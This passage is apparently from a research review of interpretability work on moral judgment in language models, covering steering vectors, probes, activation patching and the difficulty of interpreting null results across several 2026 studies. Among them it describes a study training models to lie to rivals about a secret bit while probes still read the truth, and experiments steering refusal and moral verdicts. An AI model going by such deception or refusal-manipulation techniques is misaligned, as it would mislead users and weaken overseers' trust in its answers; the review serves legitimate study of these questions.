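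Shi wrote 32 new items by hand to remove the stock phrases. The framing probe classified 19 of them correctly (59.4%), compared with the 16 expected from guessing. The word-counting classifiers did no better than guessing, but a hand-made list of keywords reached 75%. When Shi gave the model prompts with neither framing, the position of its state along the framing direction did not correlate with the style of its reasoning (r = −0.06). Shi therefore claims only that models are sensitive to how a question is framed, not that they reason in a rule-based or consequence-based way.

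### A framing effect or a push towards "acceptable"

Shi then added the framing direction to Qwen's state at layer 10, with a dose of +60 or −60 (a perturbation ratio of about 0.14 by Shi's calibration). The main results are these:

| Framing | Correct answer | Dose | Average shift towards "acceptable" (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Acceptable | +60 | +2.03 |
| Rule | Unacceptable | +60 | +2.88 |
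| Consequence | Acceptable | −60 | −0.64 |
| Consequence | Unacceptable | −60 | −1.38 |

The shifts for rule-framed and consequence-framed items have opposite signs, but they were measured at doses of opposite sign. A direction that made "acceptable" more likely for every question would produce the same pattern. Another of Shi's figures supports this explanation: across all permissive items, a dose of +60 raised the gap by an average of 2.24. If the rule-framed half rose by 2.03, the consequence-framed half must have risen by about 2.46. Shi also writes that +60 raised the gap in all four cells, and suggests that training had taught the model to associate rule framing with permissive answers.

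A sweep over layers 6 to 15 suggests instead that framing matters. At every layer, a dose of +60 moved consequence-framed permissive items 1.9 to 2.9 logits further towards "acceptable" than rule-framed ones. But at layer 10, the rule-framed permissive items fell by 1.08 in the sweep and rose by 2.03 in the main results, with the same direction and dose. Shi does not reconcile the two figures. The experiments show that the direction moves the verdict, but it is unclear whether the effect depends on the framing.

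Shi's main argument against a general push towards "acceptable" comes from ten scenarios in which the rule and consequence framings have opposite correct answers. In one, a doctor has enough of a rare medicine for one patient and must choose between a 10-year-old and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Giving it to the 70-year-old is acceptable under a first-come-first-served rule, but unacceptable if the question stresses the roughly 60 extra years of life the child would gain. A dose of +60 raised the number of correct answers to the rule-framed questions from four to seven out of ten. It changed none of the answers to the consequence-framed questions, eight of which were already correct. Shi argues that a general push would have changed answers in both groups.

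But the gap for the consequence-framed questions did rise, by 2.61 on average. Shi notes that the model may have been too confident on these questions for a rise of that size to change its answers. That would be enough to explain the result without any special link to framing. The result also depends on only three changed answers out of ten, and Shi's 95% interval for accuracy after steering runs from 35% to 91%.

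Steering raised accuracy only slightly, from 61.3% to 65.0% on the 240 test items, a net gain of nine correct answers. Eight of the nine came from consequence-framed permissive items, of which the model had originally answered only 11 out of 60 correctly. Qwen strongly favored "unacceptable" (on 59% of the items, it gave "acceptable" a probability below 10%), so pushing it the other way could correct some answers without making many others wrong. The probe for the correct answer was right on every test item, so the model could apparently have done much better with information already in its states, though the probe may have relied on quirks of the benchmark.

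Removing the two directions had almost no selective effect on the verdicts. Shi suggests that the model stores the information in several places. Shi claims that the framing direction is sufficient to move verdicts, but does not claim that it is necessary.

### Choices after a good deed

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, studied choices. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, who has received €30 too much from a utility company and can return all, half or none of it. Before the decision, the prompt mentions something unrelated that Alex did last week, which may be morally good, neutral or bad. They combined 360 such past actions with 120 decisions about helping, fairness, honesty and responsibility. They rotated the answer letters so that a preference for "A" would not be mistaken for a moral preference, and measured the probability of the most moral option in eight models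 with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

Replacing a neutral deed with a good one raised this probability in all eight models, and the rise was statistically significant in five. The largest rise was 9.7 percentage points, in Gemma 2 9B. Bad deeds had no significant effect in any model. Attributing the good deed to another person weakened its effect in four models, though in three models another person's good deed still shifted the choice.

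La Cava and Tagarelli built a steering vector by subtracting the model's average internal state after neutral deeds from its average state after good ones. They then added the vector at every token of prompts with a neutral deed, at 10% of the typical size of the state. This raised the probability of the moral option by up to 17.1 percentage points (in Gemma 2 2B), and subtracting the vector lowered it by up to 16.4 points (in Gemma 2 9B). The change was significant and in the intended direction for 14 of the 16 combinations of model and sign (vector added or subtracted).

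Averages hide how far individual choices can move. In one decision, Casey can hold a place in a queue for a friend for 30 minutes, for 15 minutes or not at all. These are the probabilities in Gemma 2 2B:

| Condition | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector subtracted | 0.9% | 15.4% | 83.7% |
| No steering | 30.3% | 64.7% | 5.0% |
| Vector added | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

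In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, adding the vector multiplied the odds of the moral option by about 12 but raised its average probability by only 0.8 points. This can happen when probabilities are already close to 0 or 1.

The vector also worked on 200 decisions from another collection, Moral Stories, in which one option follows a norm and the other breaks it, such as studying all night for an exam or hiding notes in a sleeve. In five of the eight models, adding the vector made the norm-following option more likely and subtracting it made that option less likely. The size of these shifts varied widely. Subtracting the vector lowered the probability of following the norm by 29.3 points in Ministral 8B but by 0.3 points in Llama 3.2 3B. In OLMo 2 1B, both shifts went the wrong way.

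This is good evidence that a vector derived from moral content can drive choices, including choices unlike those used to build it. It is weaker evidence about how models normally choose. Subtracting the vector made selfish choices more likely, but mentioning a real misdeed in the prompt did not reliably do so. Alex's behaviour last week also has no bearing on who should have the €30, so if the vector represents anything moral, it is more likely to be the character of the person the model is playing than the merits of the options. In six of the eight models, La Cava and Tagarelli took the vector from the last token of the prompt, where the model's internal state also reflects the decision and its options, so the vector may include a readiness to pick the generous option as well as any record of the good deed.

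### Giving money away

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B play the Dictator Game, a standard economics experiment. The player receives $100 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. The model gave 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people. It gave 49.1% when the prompt called the player "generous" and 22.1% when that one word was changed to "selfish".

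Zhang and colleagues looked for SAE features that differed between the generous and selfish prompts. They kept features whose difference had the same sign in nine versions of the prompts, which varied the amount of money and the wording. From these, they selected the 2,048 with the strongest association. They then grouped the features by the tasks that activated them most. A group of 328 features was relatively more active on mathematics and multi-step reasoning, and a group of 327 was relatively more active on questions about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions.

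To test whether the features affect giving, they ran the generous prompt but replaced selected features with their values from the selfish prompt. Replacing the reasoning group reduced giving by 10.3 points, or 38% of the 27-point difference between the two prompts. Replacing the other group reduced it by 1.0 point, and replacing an equally large random sample of the unsorted candidates reduced it by 0.6 points. These comparison features also differed between the generous and selfish prompts, so many features can vary with generosity without doing much to produce it.

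It is less clear what the effective features represent. Zhang and colleagues listed the words that each feature makes more likely. Patching the features that promote words about dividing things, such as "zero", "equal" and "split", changed the amounts substantially, while patching those that promote emotional words, such as "sad" and "happy", had little effect. But some features in the first group directly promote numbers such as "0" and "50", which are possible answers in the game. A feature that makes "50" more likely will increase giving whether or not it is related to concern for the stranger.

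Zhang and colleagues also combined the features into a steering vector and applied it to other games. In the Trust Game, the player can send money to a partner, who receives triple the amount and may return some of it. The model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. This suggests that the vector is not tied to the wording of one game, but a player can also send money out of self-interest, as an investment. In the Dictator Game, adding the vector moved the amounts towards an even split, so a preference for the middle of the range could explain part of the effect.

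As a check, they steered the model on three puzzles that require a number but don't involve anyone else's interests, such as working out the price of a ball from the combined price of a bat and a ball. The answers barely changed, so steering doesn't simply push the model towards certain numbers regardless of the question. The test is lenient, though, because each puzzle has one correct answer. If the model gives that answer a high probability, a push that could easily change how it divides $100 would leave the answer unchanged.

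In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), adding an altruism vector increased giving in the Dictator Game from $15 to as much as $55. A preference for even splits can't explain this result, because $55 is more than half. But subtracting the vector reduced generosity only slightly, and strong subtraction increased the model's offers. At high strengths, the model's stated reasoning sometimes did not match its final choice.

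Choice probabilities can also look orderly when the rest of the model's output has degraded. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), steering raised the probability of cooperating rather than defecting from 0.38 to 0.82, but the model's free text became less fluent at that strength and collapsed at higher ones. A gentler intervention, confined to the last token, could also make the model cooperate and kept its text fluent. The shift toward cooperation therefore does not require damaging the model, although the figures for the strongest steering probably do not describe a model that is working normally.

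### Adjusting how much context matters

People are more willing to break a rule to save their own family than to save strangers. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested whether models are too. Each dilemma gives the model two actions to choose between. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the model can kill the gang's leader, which is the only way to save them, or refuse to. Each dilemma has up to three variations. One spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, one describes the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaces the strangers with relatives or other people close to the decision-maker. In most of the 22 models, the variations made the rule-breaking choice 5 to 15 points more likely.

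They then built steering vectors for Llama-3.1-8B. For each dilemma i, they subtracted the state on the original text from the state on the variation, and took a weighted average:

v = Σ wᵢ (state on variation − state on original) / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the rise in the probability of breaking the rule, or zero if the probability fell, so dilemmas where the variation raised this probability most contribute most to the vector.

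Sauter and Schirmer added and subtracted up to five times the vector on 32 held-out dilemmas and fitted a straight line to the results. The table gives the effect of each variation before steering and the change per multiple of the vector. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Variation | Effect without steering (points) | Change per multiple added (points) | Effect after subtracting five multiples (points) |
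|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits spelled out | 8.9 | 2.2 | −2.1 |
| Suffering described | 2.4 | 2.6 | −10.6 |
| Close relationship | 5.8 | 1.7 | −2.7 |

All three slopes are statistically robust. Strong subtraction moved the model's choice past what it was in the original dilemma. With the suffering vector, the model became about 11 points less willing to break the rule than it had been before the suffering was described. If the vectors contained only the model's sensitivity to context, subtracting them should only have returned its choice to the original level. The vectors also raised rule-breaking in the original dilemmas, which contain no added context, by 2.0 to 2.8 points per multiple.

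On a simpler reading, the vectors partly represent a readiness to break the rule. The weighting makes this more likely, because it favours dilemmas in which the model's choice had already shifted towards breaking the rule. Sauter and Schirmer found that weighted vectors steered better than unweighted ones, which fits either reading.

The effects extended beyond dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer describe the loss in general abilities as modest, at 1 to 3 points overall, but stated judgments changed more than this average. On the part of the ETHICS benchmark that asks for everyday moral judgments, subtracting five times the suffering vector lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 58.6%. On the parts about duty and justice, accuracy stayed at about 50% at every strength, so those parts cannot be used to detect damage. A vector derived from choices can evidently affect stated judgments, though a fall in accuracy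 does not show whether the model became stricter or more lenient.

### Comparisons with non-moral vectors

Adding almost any large enough vector will change a model's answers somewhat, so the case for moral directions depends on what each experiment compared them with.

| Study | Output | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi | Stated judgment | Two random vectors | Framing direction about 2.3 times as effective |
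| La Cava and Tagarelli | Choice | Vector for pleasant but non-moral events | Moral vector significantly more effective in 14 of 16 cases |
| Zhang and colleagues | Choice | Random sample of other candidate features | 10.3 points against 0.6 |
| Sauter and Schirmer | Choice | Instructions in the prompt | Vector stronger in five of six comparisons |

At a dose of 40, Shi found that the framing direction moved the logit gap by an average of 1.72 in absolute value. Two random vectors moved it by 0.78 and 0.64, or about 40% as much. Two vectors are too few to show how much random vectors vary. They also cannot control for non-moral properties of the framing direction, such as a tendency to favour "yes", because they would not share them. Shi did find that rewriting consequence-framed questions as rule-framed ones shifted the gap about as much as steering did, so the size of the steering effect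 is at least realistic.

Only La Cava and Tagarelli tested a matched non-moral vector. They built it from pleasant events with no moral content, again compared with neutral ones, and applied it at the same layer and strength as the moral vector. The two vectors' effects differed most, by 23.4 points, when they were subtracted in Gemma 2 2B. Subtracting the moral vector never reduced generosity by that much in any model, so subtracting the pleasant-event vector must have made Gemma 2 2B more generous, by at least 7 points. These opposite effects are hard to explain if both vectors represent the same general pleasantness.

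The comparison favours the moral vector because La Cava and Tagarelli chose the layer and token position for each model partly by how clearly the moral vector outperformed the pleasant-event vector there. They made this choice on separate validation items, so the test results are not circular, but they never tested the pleasant-event vector at the location where it works best. When they put the events into the prompt instead of steering, a good deed had a significantly larger effect than a pleasant event in only two of the eight models.

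Pleasant events also differ from good deeds in more than morality, because a good deed is something a person does and reflects well on them, while a pleasant event may simply happen to someone. A record of skilled or courteous behaviour would reflect well on Alex without being a moral achievement. If a vector built from such records made Alex equally likely to return the €30, the effect would come from a favourable view of the person and not from morality in particular.

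## The case that moral information can be decoded without being used

Steering experiments show that a moral vector can change a model's answers, but not whether the model uses the same information when nobody intervenes. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz investigate this question by comparing Gemma-3-4B before and after instruction tuning. Both versions clearly represent whether a story sides with the person it describes, but only the tuned version's verdicts change with the side taken.

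### One model before and after tuning

Konrad and colleagues took fifty dilemmas from the series *Attack on Titan* and fifty from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each. In one dilemma, a servant dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version praises his loyalty. The condemning version says the people he served used a man who could not have refused. The abstract version describes the same event without names. They then asked the model whether the actions were justified.

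| Measurement | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy, sympathetic or condemning | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift of the verdict towards "Yes" (logits) | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% interval for the shift | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Dilemmas that shifted towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Alignment cosine at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The researchers always tested the probe on a dilemma that was not in its training data, so it could not succeed by memorizing the story. Its accuracy was at least 85% at every layer of both versions.

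The alignment cosine in the last row measures whether the framing pushes the internal state towards an answer:

ρ(ℓ) = cos(framing direction at layer ℓ, judgment direction)

The framing direction is the average state over sympathetic versions minus the average over condemning ones. The judgment direction is the vector the model uses to score "Yes" minus the one it uses to score "No", so moving the final state along it raises the logit gap. A cosine of 0 between the two directions means the framing moves the state at right angles to the judgment direction. In the tuned model, the cosine stays below 0.05 up to layer 22, then rises to 0.31 at layer 25. In the base model, it never exceeds about 0.05.

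Konrad and colleagues emphasise that the cosine at layer 25 is 8.4 times larger after tuning. That ratio is fragile because its denominator is close to zero. Two random directions in the 2,560-dimensional state space typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02. If the base model's cosine had been 0.02 or 0.06 instead of 0.04, the ratio would have been about 15 or 5. The rise from 0.04 to 0.31 is a more solid finding than the ratio.

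### How framing reaches the tuned model's verdict

Konrad and colleagues then intervened on the tuned model by copying the layer-20 state at the last token from one version of a dilemma into the run on another. Copying from the condemning version into the sympathetic one recovered 0.885 of the natural difference in verdict, and copying in the other direction recovered 0.521. These figures cover the 83 dilemmas that met the 2-logit cutoff. With a 4-logit cutoff, they fall to 0.787 and 0.234. The tuned model leans towards "No", with an average gap of about −12 on condemning versions, −8 on abstract ones and 0 on sympathetic ones. Patching in a condemning state also pushes the model towards "No", which may be why it recovers more of the difference.

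To find the components responsible, they scored attention heads by how strongly the framing changed their output along the judgment direction. The top ten heads were in layers 23 to 25. Replacing their output with its average cut the shift from 12.18 to 5.04 logits, so these heads account for 59% of it. Doing the same to ten random heads from the same layers changed the shift by only 0.23 logits on average. Another ten heads work against the framing, and ablating them raised the shift to 14.65 logits.

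The last intervention removed whole sets of directions from the state. Konrad and colleagues found the four directions along which the sympathetic and condemning states differed most, and tested removing them with and without their overlap with the judgment direction. The table shows how much of the verdict shift disappeared in each case.

| Removed from the state | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 28 |
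|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment direction | 20% | 65% | 81% |
| Four framing directions | 76% | 99% | 94% |
| Four framing directions, without the judgment component | 82% | 82% | 52% |
| Four random directions (largest of 20 draws) | 23% | 5% | 29% |

At layer 20, most of the framing's influence runs through directions that do not point toward "Yes" or "No", and later layers turn it into an answer. But the random directions are a lenient comparison, because the four framing directions were chosen for separating the two versions. Removing them makes the states more alike, which should shrink the shift to some degree.

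The pathway responds to more than pleasant or unpleasant language. For thirty pairs of positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather, the cosine at layer 25 was only 0.02. The pathway is less specific on the output side, where the moral framing direction also aligned with pairs such as "True" and "False" (0.16) and, more weakly, with "right" and "wrong" (0.09). Alignment with neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog" was at most 0.05.

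Framing shifted the verdicts of all ten tuned models that Konrad and colleagues tested, which came from three families and had 2 to 32 billion parameters. The shift ranged from 3.60 logits in Llama-3.1-8B to 17.75 in Qwen-2.5-32B. These results show that framing shifts tuned models' verdicts in general, but the claim that it doesn't shift base models' verdicts rests on Gemma-3-4B, the only base model in the study.

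### Is the framing really unused in the base model?

Rewriting the story is arguably itself a thorough intervention on the model's internal states. If a researcher replaced every internal state of a run on the sympathetic version with the matching state from the condemning version, the result would be the condemning run, and the verdict would move by 0.04 logits on average. Even the upper end of the interval, 0.16 logits, is 1.3% of the shift in the tuned model.

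Other work suggests that tuning leaves much of a model's moral information in place. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, trained probes on 25 checkpoints of OLMo-3 from before and after tuning, and the probes recognised moral content with 100% accuracy at every checkpoint. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) found broadly similar patterns across layers in base and tuned versions. Its probes had the harder task of reproducing people's ratings on ten moral categories, and the best model reached an R² of only 0.26, so moral information is much more decodable for coarse distinctions than for fine ones.

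*Decoded but Unused* claims in its abstract, as listed for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, that framing has "no causal effect" on the base model's judgment. This claim is stronger than the experiments support, because the patching and ablation results all come from the tuned model. The evidence for the base model is the missing shift and the flat cosine.

The flat cosine adds little evidence that the information goes unused. In the tuned model, the cosine is also below 0.05 at layer 20, where patching recovers up to 0.885 of the verdict difference, so a low value in the middle of the network does not rule out heavy use. A low value means more at the last layer, but the model computes the logit gap from that layer's state, so the cosine there is nearly a second measurement of the missing shift.

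The shift is an average over 100 dilemmas, and an interval this narrow implies that individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.6 logits. Some of this variation may come from the model responding to the framing in opposite directions in different dilemmas. Two internal routes could also cancel each other out, as they partly do in the tuned model, where some heads counteract the framing.

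The question format is a bigger worry. A base model may give both "Yes" and "No" a low probability as continuations of a question about a story, in which case the gap between them may be poor evidence of any judgment. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) guards against this when it evaluates models without a chat format. It counts a model as engaging with the answer options only if they together receive at least half of the probability. Konrad and colleagues report no such check. Format can matter even for tuned models. When Reblitz-Richardson evaluated OLMo-3 and Tulu 3 outside their chat format, the measured gap between what the models judged right and what they chose changed sign in situations with nothing at stake.

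Liga and colleagues found that base models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families do express moral preferences when the prompt is a sentence to complete. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* also reports that the moral subspace tuned models use can be recovered from base models. Neither result shows that the base version of Gemma-3-4B uses sympathetic framing, but they make it more likely that the null result comes from the Yes/No question than from base models in general.

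A technical fault could produce the same null result. Konrad and colleagues warn that the standard way of loading Gemma-3 can silently give the model random output weights, which makes the alignment cosine look like noise at every layer. They used a loader that avoids the problem, but the fault would produce the same flat cosine and missing shift. They could have ruled it out by checking that the base model correctly answers a few factual questions with "Yes" or "No".

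It is also unclear what the probe detects. In one dilemma, the sympathetic version is narrated by a man who is about to destroy most of humanity, and the condemning version by a refugee boy who dies in the attack. A probe could separate these by narrator or vocabulary without detecting any moral stance. *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier analysis of forty of the *Attack on Titan* dilemmas, controlled for writing style and got a peak accuracy of 80%. That is well above chance, but style could still account for part of the 92%. The information that the base model leaves unused may therefore be about the narrator rather than morality.

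### Unused by refusal, used by judgment

Better evidence for the second position comes from a model that uses moral information for one decision but mostly not for another. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson tested the tuned OLMo-3 on 42 pairs of matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied internal states between the two requests, but only along the first k directions of a moral subspace, and then measured how much of the full patch's effect remained on two internal signals, one that separates approval from disapproval and one that separates refusal from compliance.

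| Moral directions patched | Share of the effect on judgment | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Patching more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal levelled off near the 33% that a single harm direction achieves. Because the same patches changed judgment, the weak effect on refusal can't be explained by the patches failing to carry moral content.

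This evidence is limited because both outcomes are internal signals rather than replies, and with 42 pairs, the 95% interval for a related difference between them was −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The pattern also disappeared in Llama-3.1-8B, where the moral subspace carried 79% of the effect on judgment and 85% of the effect on refusal. So moral information can be called unused only in relation to a particular decision, and which decisions depend on it varies by model.

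### Why a readable direction may fail to steer

*Shingeki no Features* shows that a steering vector can miss information a model uses. Steering Gemma 3 4B along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the verdict gap. In the tuned version of the same model, on a larger set that includes these dilemmas, patching at layer 20 recovered more than half of the gap. So when adding a direction changes nothing, researchers can't safely conclude, as they often do, that the model doesn't use the corresponding information.

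One explanation is that the direction does not point at the output. Leaving aside the rescaling before the last step, the effect of adding a vector v has two parts:

change in logit gap = v · (judgment direction) + effect of v through later layers

If v is at right angles to the judgment direction, the first part is zero, and v can affect the judgment only if later heads or neurons respond to it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the first part to predict how well steering would work. At each layer, Billa applied the model's output weights to the internal state and measured how often the top-scoring word was already the correct answer. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the highest rate at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with steering success in five models. For continents, the peak rate was 0.70, and steering raised the probability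 of the target word by 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the peak rate was below 0.05, and steering typically raised the probability by less than 0.01.

Billa distinguishes three situations. If a flexible probe can't recover the answer, no steering method will work. If the flexible probe recovers it but the output weights don't, the information is present, but in a form that steering with a difference in means can't use. If both recover it, simple steering works. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, flexible probes recovered the answer for over 70% of the prompts in each of five kinds of task, the output weights recovered it for none, and steering had no effect.

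Billa's forecast of where steering will work is partly built into the design, because the score and the steering effect both concern the same answer words. It also predicts only whether steering works, not whether the model uses the information. In the tuned Gemma-3-4B, the representation of framing at layer 20 does not point toward the answer words, so by Billa's criterion simple steering should fail there, yet the verdict depends heavily on that representation.

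The examples averaged to make a vector may also shift the model's state in different directions. If a property moves the state by (1, 3) in half of the examples and by (1, −3) in the other half, the average is (1, 0), which omits the larger part of the shift in both groups. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this idea on Llama-2-7B-chat with 36 data sets about the behaviour and attitudes of AI assistants. Steering worked best where the differences from individual examples pointed in similar directions. Over all data sets, it pushed about a third of the answers the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50%. An average effect near zero can therefore result from large effects of opposite sign that cancel out.

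Braun (2025) concludes that one straight direction is often too simple a model of a behaviour, in a master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. This would fit the framing results, where an average direction had little effect and a set of four directions accounted for most of the shift at layer 20.

Steering may fail because the vector is added at the wrong layer or has the wrong size. A vector has no effect if it is added after the components that use the information have read it, and probe accuracy is a poor guide to the right layer. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in both models it examined, the layer where ethical frameworks were easiest to decode differed from the layer where steering had its largest estimated effect. That estimate came from a probe, however, and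 not from the models' answers. Reblitz-Richardson attributes an earlier failure to steer with a harm direction to the vector's size. A rescaled vector flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's replies to the opposite judgment.

How easily steering changes an answer also depends on the dilemma's wording and the model. *Do No Harm* tested steering on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, describing the choice either as harming one person to save many or as letting many die to avoid harming one. Switching between these descriptions changed both the models' answers and how easily steering could alter them. Llama 3.3 also resisted steering more than Llama 3.1 did. If steering fails on one dilemma in one model, that may only mean the model's answer was very firm.

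Finally, another pathway may compensate for the intervention. Intervening at the last token leaves the story's earlier tokens unchanged, so attention heads in later layers can still retrieve the original framing from them. This may be one reason why patching at layer 20 recovers only about half of the verdict difference in one direction, since the ten heads that carry most of the shift are in layers 23 to 25.

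### Authorship and truth

The same gap between what probes can decode and what models answer appears outside morality, in cases with a known correct answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. A general bias towards answering "human" can't explain a reversed ranking, because it would affect all texts alike. On average, tuning made the answers less sensitive to authorship.

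Tuning had the opposite effect for the truth of negated statements. Probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers. This failure closely resembles what Konrad and colleagues found for moral framing, but here tuning repaired it. Laubrock also swapped internal states between base and tuned versions. From the middle layers on, the repair was at the tokens after the statement, where the model processes the question, so much of the change was in how the models read out the information. Similar swaps between the two versions of Gemma-3-4B could test whether the same is true of moral framing.

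Other experiments suggest that a probe can mix used and unused information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into SAE features and compared them with the features the model's answers were most sensitive to. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features in both rankings flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features in the probe's ranking alone and 1% for random features. In medicine, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a study in which probes detected hazards with an AUROC of 98%, but four kinds of intervention failed to make the model act on them.

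A probe may also track something other than its label. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be tracking either one. When Jayabahu tested such a probe on rival cases in a Gemma-2-9B that always deceived rivals, its AUROC was 0.006, meaning it ranked the cases almost entirely backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same states, so they still encoded the true value despite the first probe's low score. Moral data sets carry the same risk whenever the sympathetic story always has the more sympathetic narrator.

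### What a convincing null result needs

A claim that a model doesn't use moral information needs a positive control, a case where the method ought to find an effect and does. *Principled Under Pressure* supplies one for every tuned model by ordering the model to take the action that breaks the norm. If the measure didn't detect the effect of that order, finding no gap elsewhere wouldn't be evidence that the model doesn't use moral information. For the base version of Gemma-3-4B, a simple control could check that the Yes/No gap separates plainly cruel acts from harmless ones.

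*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports a failed control at the token where OLMo-3 begins its answer. Moral directions that should have overlapped strongly with a moral subspace scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 threshold set by random directions. The states at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, so almost any two directions overlap there. A low score for another direction at that token would not show that moral content is absent, because the test fails to detect moral content even when it is present.

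The second requirement is a bound on the effect. With the usual 5% significance level, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

*Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents whose tools fail silently, cautions against treating its own null results as evidence that two conditions were equivalent. With 114 pairs per comparison, most of its controls could detect only differences of at least 17 to 19 percentage points. Positive controls don't remove this problem. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotional responses to sound, passed its controls but still had too few trials per person to detect any plausible effect in an individual.

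By this standard, the estimate of no shift in Gemma-3-4B is precise. Its interval implies a standard error of about 0.064 logits and a minimum detectable effect of about 0.18. But the result lacks a scale for judging the size of an effect, such as the difference in logits between plainly cruel and plainly harmless acts in the base model. If that difference is 10 logits, a limit of 0.16 on the effect of framing is tiny, but if it is only 0.3, framing could have half as much influence as the difference between cruelty and harmlessness.

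The internal test would need the same two safeguards. A researcher could copy framing states between versions of a dilemma at each layer of the base model, using sentence completions in which the model has been shown to prefer kind acts to cruel ones. If the natural difference between versions stayed close to zero, the recovery score would be unreliable, and the researcher would have to report the raw change in logits with its interval. Repeating the patch with states from kind and cruel acts would show how large a change the method can detect. If framing states moved the verdict by no more than a small fraction of that amount at any layer, the researcher could reasonably call the framing information causally inert for that kind of prompt.

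## The case that verdicts come from general evaluation, not from moral machinery

A language model may use the same internal components to judge that a theft is wrong, a remark is rude or a shortcut is unwise. If it does, experiments that change those components and measure only moral answers will make the components seem specific to morality. Liga and colleagues argue that models work this way. They studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and found no attention heads specific to moral judgment.

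Their experiments fill a gap in earlier work, including some of their own. In *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?* (2025), Liga and Yu steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the neurons whose activity differed most between the two versions of a moral sentence. Steering in one direction shifted the judgment, and steering in the other reversed the shift. But they compared the moral prompts only with neutral ones, so the same neurons might shift non-moral judgments just as well, such as judgments about table manners.

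### Three readings of a "moral" head

The 2026 study began with a similar search. Liga and colleagues took 73 pairs of moral sentences ending in "is morally", such as one about lying to save innocent lives and one about lying to save face in public. They patched the output of one attention head at a time from the better sentence in a pair into the worse one, and recorded how far the verdict moved. They did the same with 32 neutral pairs, such as sentences about the weather in Paris in summer and in winter. In each model, they kept the ten heads whose effects on the moral pairs most exceeded their effects on the neutral ones.

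These heads could be responding to one of three things. If they respond to moral content, they should matter more for a theft than for a rude remark, whether or not the prompt contains the word "morally". If they respond to judgments of conduct by any norm, they should matter equally for the theft and the rude remark, and less for a description of the weather. If they respond to the word "morally", they should matter for any phrase that comes before the word, and for almost nothing when the word is missing.

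The original pairs can't separate these readings, because the neutral sentences differed from the moral ones in subject, ending and answer words all at once. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote new pairs, in which the two versions differ by one to three tokens:

| Standard | Pairs kept | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
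| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Taste | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

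Five people who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs. The 227 pairs that stayed in the study were those for which at least four raters agreed on which version was better and identified the intended class of standard (moral, some other norm or none). On a scale from 0 to 3 for moral relevance, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

Each phrase appeared in two main prompts, one ending in "is morally" and one ending in "is". Both began with a sentence calling a sunny day good and another calling a flat tyre bad, since a model rarely completes a bare "is" with a word of praise or blame. The score adds up the probabilities of many answer words:

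S = P(14 favourable words) − P(14 unfavourable words)

The model's verdict on a pair is the gap between S for the better version and S for the worse one.

### Why raw effects make most heads look moral

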